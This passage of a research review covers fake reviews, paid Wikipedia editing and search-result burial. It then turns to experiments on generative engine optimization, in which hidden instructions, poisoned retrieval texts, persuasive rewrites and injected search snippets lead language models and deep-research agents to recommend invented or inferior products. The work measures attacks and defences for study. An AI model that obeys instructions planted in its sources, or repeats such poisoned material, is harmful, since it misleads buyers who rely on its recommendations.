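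Later ratings fit Mayzlin's prediction that inferior products get more promotion better than Dellarocas's helpful case, in which better companies manipulate more. If the sellers who bought reviews had good products, their ratings should have held up once real customers arrived. Instead, one-star reviews became much more common, especially for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days. Two months after those campaigns ended, more than 20% of new ratings had one star.

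This favours Mayzlin's prediction, at least for little-known products on Amazon. It isn't conclusive, because customers may rate a product extra harshly when they feel its score is too high. Even then, they had expected a better product than they got.

### What proof of purchase prevents

The hotel study suggests that proof of purchase reduces faking, but it did not prevent fake reviews on Amazon, because the paid reviewers had bought the products. Of the reviews that Amazon eventually deleted from these products, 98% came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up.

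The difference probably lies in who receives the money. Suppose a product sells for $33, and making it, delivering it and paying Amazon's fee cost the seller $15. A seller who refunds a reviewer is only returning the $33 from the sale, so the review costs the seller $15. A rival who wants to post a bad review has to spend $33, and the target earns a profit from the sale. Requiring proof of purchase therefore makes attacking a competitor much more expensive than praising one's own product. That also fits the hotel data, where the clearest sign of fraud was the extra bad reviews on the site that didn't require a booking.

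Verification can also hurt honest users by reducing the number of reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues note that Expedia had far fewer reviews than TripAdvisor. A small inn might have too few to be useful, and each fake that gets through has more influence when there are fewer genuine reviews.

### How quickly the fakes disappeared

Amazon was fairly good at recognizing suspicious reviews. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook, compared with 23% on competing products. The deleted reviews tended to have higher ratings, more photographs and longer text, which is what sellers asked their recruits for.

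Amazon was much worse at deleting fake reviews in time. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days and the average for more than 100, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon acted, most sellers had received the extra sales. In the profit formula, the removal rate was too low to matter much.

In the March 2020 purge, faster removal stopped the affected sellers from building up reviews, and their sales kept falling. None of the search-spam studies observed anything comparable. Unlike ordinary page removal, the purge was concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. Deleting one reviewer's reviews hurts many sellers at once, and a reviewer with a US account and a credible history takes longer to replace than a web page.

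Shared reviewers can also help to identify sellers who buy reviews. A later study, described in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, looked for products that had an unusual number of reviewers in common. These sellers have to recruit from a fairly small group, which leaves clusters in the data even when each review looks convincing. Finding thousands of new recruits is harder for a seller than telling existing ones to write longer reviews.

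### The American rule on fake reviews

Before 2024, US authorities already treated fake reviews as deception, but the penalties could be modest. MetroMBA's *BU, Harvard Professors Publish Research on Fraudulent Yelp Reviews* reports that New York fined 19 firms a total of $350,000, an average of about $18,400 each. Luca estimates that one extra star could add $50,000 to $90,000 a year in sales for a restaurant with $1 million in annual revenue, though only part of that would be profit.

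The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, finalized a stricter rule in August 2024 that took effect in October. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by insiders or relatives who don't disclose the connection. It also bans a company from presenting its own review site as independent. The FTC can now go straight to federal court and seek more than $53,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

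If a court counted each of 20 fake reviews as a violation, the maximum penalty would exceed $1 million. But with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be about $1,060, which a successful campaign could easily earn back.

By late December 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had counted only one case alleging a violation of the rule. In that case, the FTC accused Growth Cave mainly of making false claims about earnings, but also of using testimonials from people who hid that they worked for the company. That month the FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name.

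In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the Consumer Reviews Rule and other laws (Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026)). According to the complaint, the company posed as a home repair business but employed no technicians, and created fake listings with addresses near its customers' homes.

Other recent cases combine accusations about reviews with more serious ones. In October 2026 a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accused of deceptive review practices and of making false promises to victims of sexual blackmail. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included suppressing negative reviews, breaking shipping promises and making misleading statements about its supply chains, according to Newsroom America. Because the settlement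 covered all of these claims, its size is a poor guide to the penalty for manipulating reviews alone.

In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates reviews. Mondaq reports that the agency later set the order aside because it concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Companies that post fake reviews remain liable, but the FTC is now less likely to pursue the suppliers of the software.

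There is still no good measurement of whether the rule has reduced fake reviews. A few cases in two years look small beside the 1,500 or so products that one research team found in nine months on one marketplace. But a business with a reputation to protect may stop after reading about someone else's fine, and a count of cases would not capture that.

### Paid editing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia can't ask for proof of purchase, and most of its editors use pseudonyms. It relies on volunteers who look for "sockpuppets", multiple accounts secretly run by one operator, by searching for accounts that behave alike.

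Wiki-PR, a Texas company founded in 2010, offered to create, edit and monitor Wikipedia articles for paying clients, and said it managed the Wikipedia presence of more than 12,000 clients. Volunteers began an investigation in 2012 that led editors to block more than 250 accounts in 2013. Wiki-PR's chief executive replied that the company paid hundreds of real people, but secretly coordinating them also broke Wikipedia's rules.

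Wiki-PR's need for sources helped expose it. Wikipedia articles have to cite published material, so the company cited articles it had planted on content farms and other sites that accept text from anyone. It used the same sites repeatedly, so once volunteers knew which ones, they could search for other Wikipedia articles that cited them. A manipulator who needs outside support for a claim therefore leaves evidence that a single fake review doesn't.

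In October 2013 Wikipedia's community banned the company and everyone who worked for it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, then sent the company a legal demand to stop, and in June 2014 it changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose who was paying them. Several large public relations firms promised to comply.

In August 2015, after a two-month investigation, Wikipedia administrators blocked 381 accounts in a network they named Orangemoody. The operators looked for businesses and individuals whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected or deleted, often for being too promotional. Some posed as administrators and demanded money to publish and protect the article. The operators may have caused some of the deletions themselves. Administrators deleted more than 200 articles that the network had created.

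The disclosure rule alone doesn't stop someone who is willing to commit extortion, but it does make enforcement easier, because volunteers need to show only that someone secretly paid for an edit. Without the rule, they would have to argue over whether each flattering sentence was accurate or balanced. The rule also gives agencies that want to behave honestly a way to do so, usually by proposing changes openly.

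The number of blocked accounts can't show whether the rule reduced paid editing. The rise from about 250 accounts to 381 could reflect more manipulation, better detection or one unusually careless operator. Neither figure includes networks that volunteers never found.

Bans have a similar limitation. Two of Wiki-PR's founders had started another firm, Status Labs, in 2012. Former employees later told the Wall Street Journal that Status Labs kept editing clients' articles after the ban on Wiki-PR. Wiki-PR's website still advertised its services in June 2025 and was still online in October 2026, although its security certificate had expired and the business may be dormant.

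### Burying bad results

Status Labs sells reputation management, and its clients have included Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after journalists exposed its false claims. The basic service is to surround an unwelcome article with more favourable ones in search results. If the article ranks third and each page shows ten results, eight others have to overtake it to push it onto the second page. That may be feasible for a little-known dentist, whose name appears on few websites, but it is much harder for a company that newspapers write about every week.

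Favourable pages, such as professional profiles or interviews, can be honest. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Status Labs had created websites that imitated news outlets and filled them with positive articles about its clients. Google News included some of these sites. Readers could then mistake a client's publicity for independent reporting, and Google's software could misclassify it in the same way.

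How well burial works is uncertain. A successful client has no reason to publicize the result, and a critical newspaper article about a reputation firm tends to bring the old story back into the news. No study comparable to the hotel or Amazon research has measured burial against a comparison group of similar names that nobody tried to clean up.

### Removal, lawful and fraudulent

In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that individuals can ask a search engine to remove pages from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or out of date. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the information, so a person with an old, minor debt has a much stronger case than a politician with a recent fraud conviction. The original page stays online, and searches for other words can still return it.

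Copyright law offers a faster way to get material removed, but it is also easier to abuse. US law protects website hosts and search engines from liability for users' infringements if they promptly remove material after receiving a valid notice. Checking who wrote an article takes time, so removing it is often the safer choice. A manipulator can publish a copy of an article with a false earlier date and claim that the original is the copy. The real author can object, but the article may stay down for two weeks or more.

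Eliminalia was a Spanish firm that promised to erase clients' pasts from the internet. In 2023 the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners published an investigation of the firm based on nearly 50,000 leaked internal documents. They reported that its clients included people whom authorities had accused or convicted of serious crimes, and that the firm had used false copyright complaints to remove material about them and a network of fake news sites to bury it. The firm impersonated officials or other third parties in some of the complaints.

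Leaked files are strong evidence of what a company did and for whom, because its staff weren't writing for outsiders, but they are weaker evidence that the work succeeded. An internal record that a link has disappeared from search results doesn't show how long it stayed away, or whether another newspaper's account of the same events replaced it.

Whether a delisting request is lawful or abusive depends on how someone makes it, not on how embarrassing the page is. Someone who openly asks Google to remove an accurate report of an old conviction may have a weak case, but Google can weigh it and refuse. With a false copyright notice, the host can't weigh the real case because it has been given the wrong facts. If hosts tried to stop such fraud by making all removals slow and difficult, they would also hurt people with a genuine right to privacy.

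### Which protections had a measurable effect

| Protection | Best measurement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of purchase | Fewer suspicious hotel reviews on Expedia than on TripAdvisor | Amazon sellers refunded the purchase |
| Filtering and deletion | The 2020 purge removed the sales benefit for sellers it caught in time | Deletion normally came after the campaign |
| Disclosure rules | None, only counts of accounts that volunteers caught | Dishonest editors ignore them |
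| Fines and lawsuits | None, only counts of cases and settlements | The chance of getting caught seems low |

Fast filtering has the best evidence, since it is the only one of the four whose effect on sales anyone has measured. Proof of purchase has the next best evidence and seems most useful against attacks on rivals. The other two may still deter respectable companies, but no one has run a test that could show this.

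Products also kept their better positions in Amazon's search results after Amazon had deleted many of their fake reviews. He and colleagues suggest lowering those positions at the same time, which could be a powerful measure. A rival might post obvious fakes to get a competitor's product demoted, but requiring proof of purchase would make this expensive, because the rival would have to buy the product for each fake review.

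## Laboratory experiments with manipulated pages and product descriptions

In laboratory experiments, researchers write the fake material themselves, so they know exactly what changed. Researchers who studied hotels, Amazon sellers and hacked websites had to infer which material was fake. Laboratory researchers typically give a language model a buyer's question and a set of candidate pages or product listings, and record its answer. They then alter one candidate, ask again, and measure how far the product rose in the ranking or how much more often the answer named it.

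Models favour some positions in a list, so careful experimenters shuffle the candidates and use the same orders before and after changing the text. Some also test a truthful rewrite of the same length, because new text might change a product's ranking even if it isn't manipulative.

| Kind of alteration | What it does to the page | Example for a blood pressure monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Addresses the AI system instead of the buyer | Hidden text about which monitor to choose |
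| Machine-optimized text | Adds words that a program found by trial and error | A string that may look like gibberish |
| Persuasive rewriting | Presents the product more convincingly | A confident, well-organized description |
| Fabricated evidence | Invents support or hides a drawback | An accuracy trial that never took place |
| Bare mention | Names the brand without praising it | A passing reference in an article on home health |

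These kinds overlap in practice. A language model that rewrites a page to include more statistics may invent them, which turns persuasion into fabrication.

### The first experiments

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, rewrote one of them in one of nine styles, and measured that page's share of the answer by counting the words in sentences that cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences.

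An unaltered page accounted for 19.3% of the answer, about what one would expect with five sources. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. The widely repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by 40% comes from the quotation result, since 27.2 is 41% more than 19.3. Keyword stuffing, which worked on early search engines, lowered the share to 17.7%. The measure did not consider whether the added statistics were true.

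Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. Adding citations then more than doubled the visibility of the page that Google ranked fifth and reduced the top page's by 30%. The researchers saw this as good news for small websites. But the five pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, so if every site pays for the same service, a site can gain visibility only if another loses it.

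Nestaas and colleagues put pages for invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search product, to choose between these and real cameras. Adding an instruction to the AI model on an invented camera's page raised the camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. Placing the instruction on an unrelated page worked at most a quarter of the time in Bing, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer didn't mention that page, so a reader could not have traced the instruction.

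When all four competing products used such instructions, each got fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model tested through the AI search product Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. Some of the lost recommendations went to no product at all, whereas in Chu and Hou's skincare experiments the recommendations that manipulators lost went to the famous brand. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the Bing figures predate those protections.

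Nestaas and colleagues had to tell Bing to look at their website, because an ordinary search would not have found it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, treated getting found as a separate problem. The system has to pick the planted text for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the planter's answer after reading it (the generation condition). The researchers wrote texts to meet both conditions and added five per question to a database of 2.68 million ordinary texts. The system then gave the false answer 97% of the time.

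The five planted texts compete only with the few others that the system retrieves, not with all 2.68 million in the database. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Zou and colleagues also knew each question in advance and assumed that an attacker could add text to the database. A company promoting a monitor would have to guess how buyers will phrase their questions and get its pages into a search engine's results.

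### Fifteen methods on one scale

By 2026 there were many methods of manipulation, and most papers had tested their own with their own products, prompts and scoring. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, scored 15 methods in the same way. (Aggarwal and colleagues' set of test questions has the same name but is unrelated.) They used 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and made each of the 729 items the target in turn. A model ranked every list in ten random orders, before and after the alteration, and the researchers took the target's median rank. The gain is

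$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{rank before}-\text{rank after}}{L-1}$$

where *L* is the length of the list. An item that climbs from seventh to fourth place out of ten gains 3/9, or 0.33.

Three of the methods used the ranking model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to search for a string of words that would raise the target's ranking. In ten others, a language model without access to the ranking system rewrote the text, using a different style for each method. The last two had a language model write a persuasive addition. One made only a single attempt, while the other, called TAP, tested many additions on the ranking system and refined the most successful ones.

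### Why access to the weights did not help

The methods that used the weights did worst, gaining 0.013 to 0.031, or less than a third of a place in a list of ten. The six best rewriting styles gained 0.079 to 0.125. TAP gained 0.179, or about 1.6 places, and moved 24% of its targets to the top. However, its lead over the best rewriting style was not statistically significant.

The likely reason is that each weight-based method had fitted its string to one particular prompt, the instructions that surround the listings when the model ranks them, and the benchmark used a different one. A persuasive description remains persuasive when the prompt changes. Unlike the other methods, TAP could also test its additions under the benchmark's prompt. An attacker with both the weights and the right prompt might do much better, but the benchmark did not include one.

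The averages also count each of the five collections of lists equally, regardless of size. Counting each target equally instead raises the score of RAF, a weight-based method, from 0.026 to 0.097, above the single persuasive addition but still below TAP and most of the leading rewriting styles.

A monitor maker can't see the weights behind ChatGPT, but it can rewrite its listing and ask ChatGPT what it recommends. TAP, which uses this kind of trial and error, needed an average of only 74 ranking runs per target.

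### How a scoring script multiplied a result by five

Nimase and colleagues scored texts produced by one weight-based method, StealthRank, twice with the same model, first using StealthRank's own script and then using the shared script. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with the shared one. That difference of 0.20 is larger than the average gain of any method on that model under the shared script. On one collection of 30 products, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

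StealthRank's script differed from the shared script in four ways. It used an older model's chat template, the markers that show where instructions end and a reply begins. It also laid out the products and worded the buyer's request differently. Only the shared script took the median over ten product orders.

Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which mattered most. But StealthRank had fitted its texts to its own format and wording, so a large drop under a new script would be expected if the prompt was the cause. A company that sells GEO and tests its work with one fixed prompt could make the same mistake without intending to deceive.

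The methods' gains varied in size across four ranking models, but their order was similar, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. The best all-round rewriting style gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest model to influence.

### Catching the altered listings

Nimase and colleagues tried three filters that a platform could use. The first was a list of promotional words and phrases. The second measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. The third used an AI model to judge whether a listing contained material meant to influence a ranking. They set this AI judge so that it wrongly flagged 6% of unaltered listings, the same rate as the word list.

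| Method | Gain | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after judge | Gain left after word list | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Single persuasive addition | 0.053 | 15% | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| TAP, Llama model writing | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen model writing | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
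| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Measuring perplexity exposed only the weight-based strings. The other methods produced text that was more predictable than the original listings, so a perplexity filter would let it through. The judge and the word list caught different edits, so using both catches more, but the combination also flagged 10% of the unaltered listings.

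False alarms become a serious problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose a shop has 10,000 listings, 100 of them altered by TAP with Qwen as the writing model. The judge would catch 22 of these and wrongly flag 594 honest ones, so only about 1 flagged listing in 28 would be manipulated. A shop could ask a person to check the flagged listings, but it could hardly remove them all automatically. None of the methods was designed to fool the judge, so the judge could perform worse once sellers know about it.

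### Getting flawed products recommended

A higher rank does little harm if the product suits the buyer, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured how often manipulation got a model to recommend products that were a poor fit. They wrote 600 requests in six categories, including baby monitors, office chairs and software that transcribes meetings, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect candidate products and web sources. GPT-5.5 then labelled each product by whether it met the buyer's firm requirements and how well it matched the buyer's other preferences. People checked these labels in 60 cases.

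For each request, the researchers chose three inferior products and rewrote one seller-controlled source at a time, leaving everything else unchanged. They tested 22 kinds of manipulation. For example, if the cheapest plan for meeting software lacked a feature the buyer needed, the rewritten source might falsely state that the plan included it, leave out the limitation, or be disguised as an independent buyer's guide.

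| Model | Inferior product in top three, truthful rewrite | Inferior product in top three, realistic manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |

The right-hand column averages the eight kinds of manipulation that most resemble what a seller might publish. The largest single effect was on Devstral, where a page that used every technique at once raised the rate from 12.7% to 95.9%.

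On Gemma and Qwen, the most effective page was a comparison note that left out the drawback, added vague language that sounded like evidence, and made the product stand out. It did not falsely claim that the product met the requirement. Checking a page's claims one by one would not reveal what it had omitted.

Manipulation did less damage to the top three as a whole than to first place. Gemma's top three included one of the best-fitting products 67.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% after a truthful rewrite, so a buyer who compared all three would often still see a good option. But the product in first place broke a firm requirement in 75.6% of Gemma's answers, up from 16.9%, and many people may consider only that product.

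Wen and colleagues also compared Gemma's answers before and after manipulation. The product reached the top three 92.8% of the time when the answer overlooked its drawback, and still did so 58.6% of the time when the answer recognized the drawback.

The best of five simple defences was to have the model list the evidence for and against important claims before ranking anything. This lowered the inferior product's rate to 39.1% on Qwen, 49.9% on Gemma and 73.2% on Devstral, all still far above the rates with truthful text. Telling the model to ignore instructions in its sources changed the rate by at most three points, because many of the strongest pages contained no instructions. Asking for reasons and citations raised the rate slightly on two of the three models, so a citation does not show that the model checked its recommendation.

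### One neutral mention

Kriplani (2026) tested a much subtler kind of manipulation in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*. One sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles, on subjects such as fitness and travel, was changed to name one of 60 invented brands. The new sentence was not allowed to recommend the brand, call it better than others or make unsupported claims about it. AI agents chose where to make the change, wrote the new sentence and checked it.

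A search system divided the articles into short passages and gave a model the ten closest to each question. The questions never named a brand. Some were about the subject of a particular article, and others were about the wider category. Each article also had two versions, one with a brand from its own field and one with a brand from another field.

| Question | Brand's field | Passage with the brand in the top ten | GPT-5-mini named the brand | GPT-5-mini recommended it |
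|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the article's subject | Same as article | 82.2% | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| About the article's subject | Different | 76.1% | 56.4% | 33.5% |
| About the wider category | Same as article | 48.0% | 35.3% | 24.6% |
| About the wider category | Different | 45.3% | 29.5% | 17.5% |

The headline figure of 62.7% comes from questions that a model wrote from the article containing the brand. The category questions are a better guide to what an advertiser could expect, and their mention rates ranged from 18% to 35% across five models. Rates would probably be lower on the open web, where the altered page would compete with far more than 999 others.

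One reason a model would recommend a brand from one neutral sentence about it may be that the collection excluded product round-ups and articles full of brand names. If a question called for a product, the invented brand was probably one of the few names available. A monitor maker might therefore get more from a mention in an article about healthy ageing than from a place in a list of 20 monitors.

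Simply asking a language model to insert the brand produced a mention rate of 44.2%, and the elaborate writing procedure raised it to 62.7%. Eight people judged 50 altered paragraphs and called 31% of those written with the elaborate procedure promotional, compared with 57% of the simple ones. The test included no unaltered paragraphs, so it can't show whether readers would notice anything unusual.

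### Deep-research agents and pages that anyone can edit

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied how an outsider could get text into the material that deep-research agents read. These agents divide a question into parts, run many searches and write a report with citations. The researchers found that searches on the same topic repeatedly returned some of the same pages, including pages to which anyone can add text. An outsider could therefore target the agents through those pages without being able to predict the searches.

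The researchers ran 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google results and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch and cancelling Comcast's internet service, with many wordings for each topic. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

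To see how widely one page could reach, Zhang and colleagues calculated its recurrence:

$$\rho(u)=\frac{\text{questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved page }u}{\text{all questions on the topic}}$$

A Reddit thread that turns up for 12 of a topic's 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.75. In every system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-editable page that turned up for two or more questions. The opportunity for manipulation varied greatly by topic. STORM retrieved 48 such pages for cancelling Comcast but only one for weight-loss supplements.

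Outsiders can see which pages commercial agents cite, but not which other pages they read. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much harder to influence through user-generated content, although it could be reading such content without citing it.

### Thirteen added words

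Zhang and colleagues placed software between the agent and the search service and posted nothing online. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the end of the page's snippet, the short extract that accompanies a search result. The added words promoted an invented business or product. A snippet has only about 25 words, so the addition was a large part of what the agent read about that page. If no search returned the page, the agent saw unaltered results.

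Let *E* mean that the agent received the altered snippet, and *M* that its report named the invented entity. No report named the entity without the snippet, so

$$\Pr[M]=\Pr[E]\times\Pr[M\mid E]$$

| System and questions | Received the snippet, Pr[*E*] | Named the entity after receiving it | Named the entity overall, Pr[*M*] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, 11 topics | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM, 11 topics | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
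| OmniThink, 11 topics | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, supplements | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

In 1,000 runs of Co-STORM on the 11 topics, the agent would receive the altered snippet 606 times. The report would name the entity in about 307 of those runs (50.6%), or 30.7% of all runs. The study's abstract presents 38% to 51% as the share of all reports that name the entity, but that range covers only runs in which the agent received the snippet. Across all runs, the range is 22% to 37%.

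This is a simpler version of Tannenbaum's identity. Most of the terms drop out because no model has learned about a business that doesn't exist. For the same reason, Pr[*M*] is also the added chance *d* in the profit formula. The 0.3 in the earlier example falls within the measured range.

Targeting three pages instead of one raised STORM's Pr[*E*] from 76.2% to 87.5% and its Pr[*M* | *E*] from 48.6% to 52.4%. The overall rate therefore rose from 37.1% to 45.8%, mostly because the snippet reached the agent more often.

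Whether an agent that received the snippet went on to name the invented company or currency depended heavily on the topic. When they had received the snippet, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in 67% of reports and STORM named it in all of them. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. Perhaps an unknown roadside assistance company is more believable than an unknown currency.

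In a separate test on the Comcast questions, longer additions seemed to make Co-STORM name the entity more often. With an eight-word addition, it always cited the page but named the entity only 15% of the time. The rate was 72% with about 13 words and 100% with about 21. In the main experiment, however, the rate for the same system and topic with about 13 words was 41%. The exact wording or chance evidently makes a large difference, so rates for a single topic are rough.

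An agent that reads whole pages instead of snippets is only a little harder to influence. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, and the planted text made up no more than 4% of what the agents retrieved. When the agents received this text, they still named the entity in 30% to 53% of reports. A manipulator who got a comment voted to the top might do better, because the end of a thread is an unfavourable position.

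### The supplement test

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognized similar attempts there and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues then collected 460 questions from such communities, about substances with little good evidence behind them, and tested whether Co-STORM would suggest a compound that doesn't exist.

The agent received the altered snippet for 99 of the questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of all reports. That is a third of Co-STORM's rate on the original topics, almost entirely because the agent retrieved the snippet less often. When it did receive the snippet, it named the invented entity 46.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original topics. The supplement questions were more varied and so shared fewer pages, which seems to offer some protection. The possible danger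 to health did not make the agent much more careful.

### The defences and what they cost

Blocking user-generated sites stops this attack on the sites that the block covers. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM:

| Measure per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Final citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
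| Report quality, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The study describes this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is tiny. The researchers argue that their scores, which come from an AI model and a text-similarity measure, don't capture the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible because someone trying to cancel Comcast may learn more from a frustrated customer than from Comcast, but it needs to be tested with real readers. Blocking also removes honest advice and does nothing about smaller forums or hacked websites that aren't on the list.

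A model could also inspect each snippet. Checking only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking everything would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted snippets such a check would catch.

Perplexity filters, which remove the least predictable text, failed for the same reason as in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so the filters would have removed real people's comments first.

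Checking the finished report did not work either. Reports that named the invented entity resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it is, because reports on different questions should differ anyway. It also assumes that the defender has a clean report to compare with. Still, one added recommendation barely changes a long report, so overall similarity is unlikely to reveal it.

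### How far the results carry over

Most GEO research keeps the set of candidate pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes. SafeGEO and Nimase and colleagues' benchmark both do this, so their results correspond to Pr[*M* | *E*]. If a manipulated page like those Wen and colleagues tested reached Gemma in only 21.5% of cases, as in the supplement test, the 79.6% success rate would fall to about 17%.

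Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval with real Google results, but these are an imperfect stand-in for a commercial AI product. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that Google's results include only some of the sources that ChatGPT cites, and that the signals that predict a citation differ between versions of ChatGPT. Results from an experiment on one version may therefore not hold for the next.

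Invented brands make experiments cleaner and safer, since the model can't have learned about them and nobody harms a real company. But they could bias the results in either direction, because an unknown brand has neither a reputation to help it nor bad reviews for a search to find. These experiments are even weaker evidence about attacks on a rival, because most of them only tested promotion.

Many of the models were small or old when tested. It isn't clear that better models resist manipulation more. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, but in Kriplani's experiment GPT-5-mini named the planted brand more often than four open models did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most robust model in SafeGEO, still put the inferior product in its top three 72.6% of the time. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

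The 2026 experiments altered one page or product at a time, or at most several pages for the same entity. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) had earlier tried letting several sellers rewrite their pages at once, which is closer to a real market. If Chu and Hou's results are typical, each seller's gain would fall quickly as rivals did the same.

Moderators could also remove planted text, and search engines take time to pick it up. Zhang and colleagues measured neither effect. If the text were both online and in the search engine's index for 40% of the period that matters to the seller, Pr[*E*] for Co-STORM would fall from 60.6% to 24.2%, and the overall mention rate from 30.7% to about 12%. Faster moderation would lower both figures further, without any change to the model.

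## Live-web experiments and audits of what AI search cites

Most laboratory experiments don't test whether a planted page gets into a search system's index, comes up for the right question and reaches the model. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests all of these steps. A team from Fudan University in Shanghai published invented material on public websites and watched which AI search products picked it up.

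### The sites that ten platforms cite

To choose where to publish, Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions in March 2026. The platforms were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) and six Chinese platforms. A quarter of the questions were requests for product recommendations, and the rest were about technical documentation, news and opinions.

The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Grok cited 52 pages per question and Alibaba's Qwen fewer than 7, so Grok supplied 36% of the total. Baidu's Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most-cited websites, while DeepSeek took 20.5% from its top 20. Some Chinese platforms strongly favoured their owners' sites. Doubao, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times their share on the other platforms.

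On average, two platforms shared only about 7 of their 20 most cited websites, so a seller who wants a client to appear on every platform has to publish in many places.

In April the researchers checked whether strangers could post on 22 of the frequently cited sites. They tried to open three accounts on each site and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult on 15 of the sites, and 18 of the 22 published new posts within minutes. Reddit was harder because new accounts need "karma" (points from other users) and strict moderators delete posts.

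On average, 8.2 of a platform's ten most cited websites accept posts from ordinary users. This figure overstates how much of the cited material ordinary users wrote, since a citation to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's video. Still, a newcomer can often publish on websites that a platform already cites.

### An invented concept, an opinion and a keyboard

Liu and colleagues then published 27 articles on three topics across nine sites. Two topics were invented: an engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" and a keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. As markers, each article contained made-up names and figures that the researchers had not found anywhere beforehand, so an answer that repeated one had almost certainly drawn on the planted text.

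Eight of the ten platforms cited the invented concept within seven days. The other two topics did much worse:

| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Answers that cited a planted article | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
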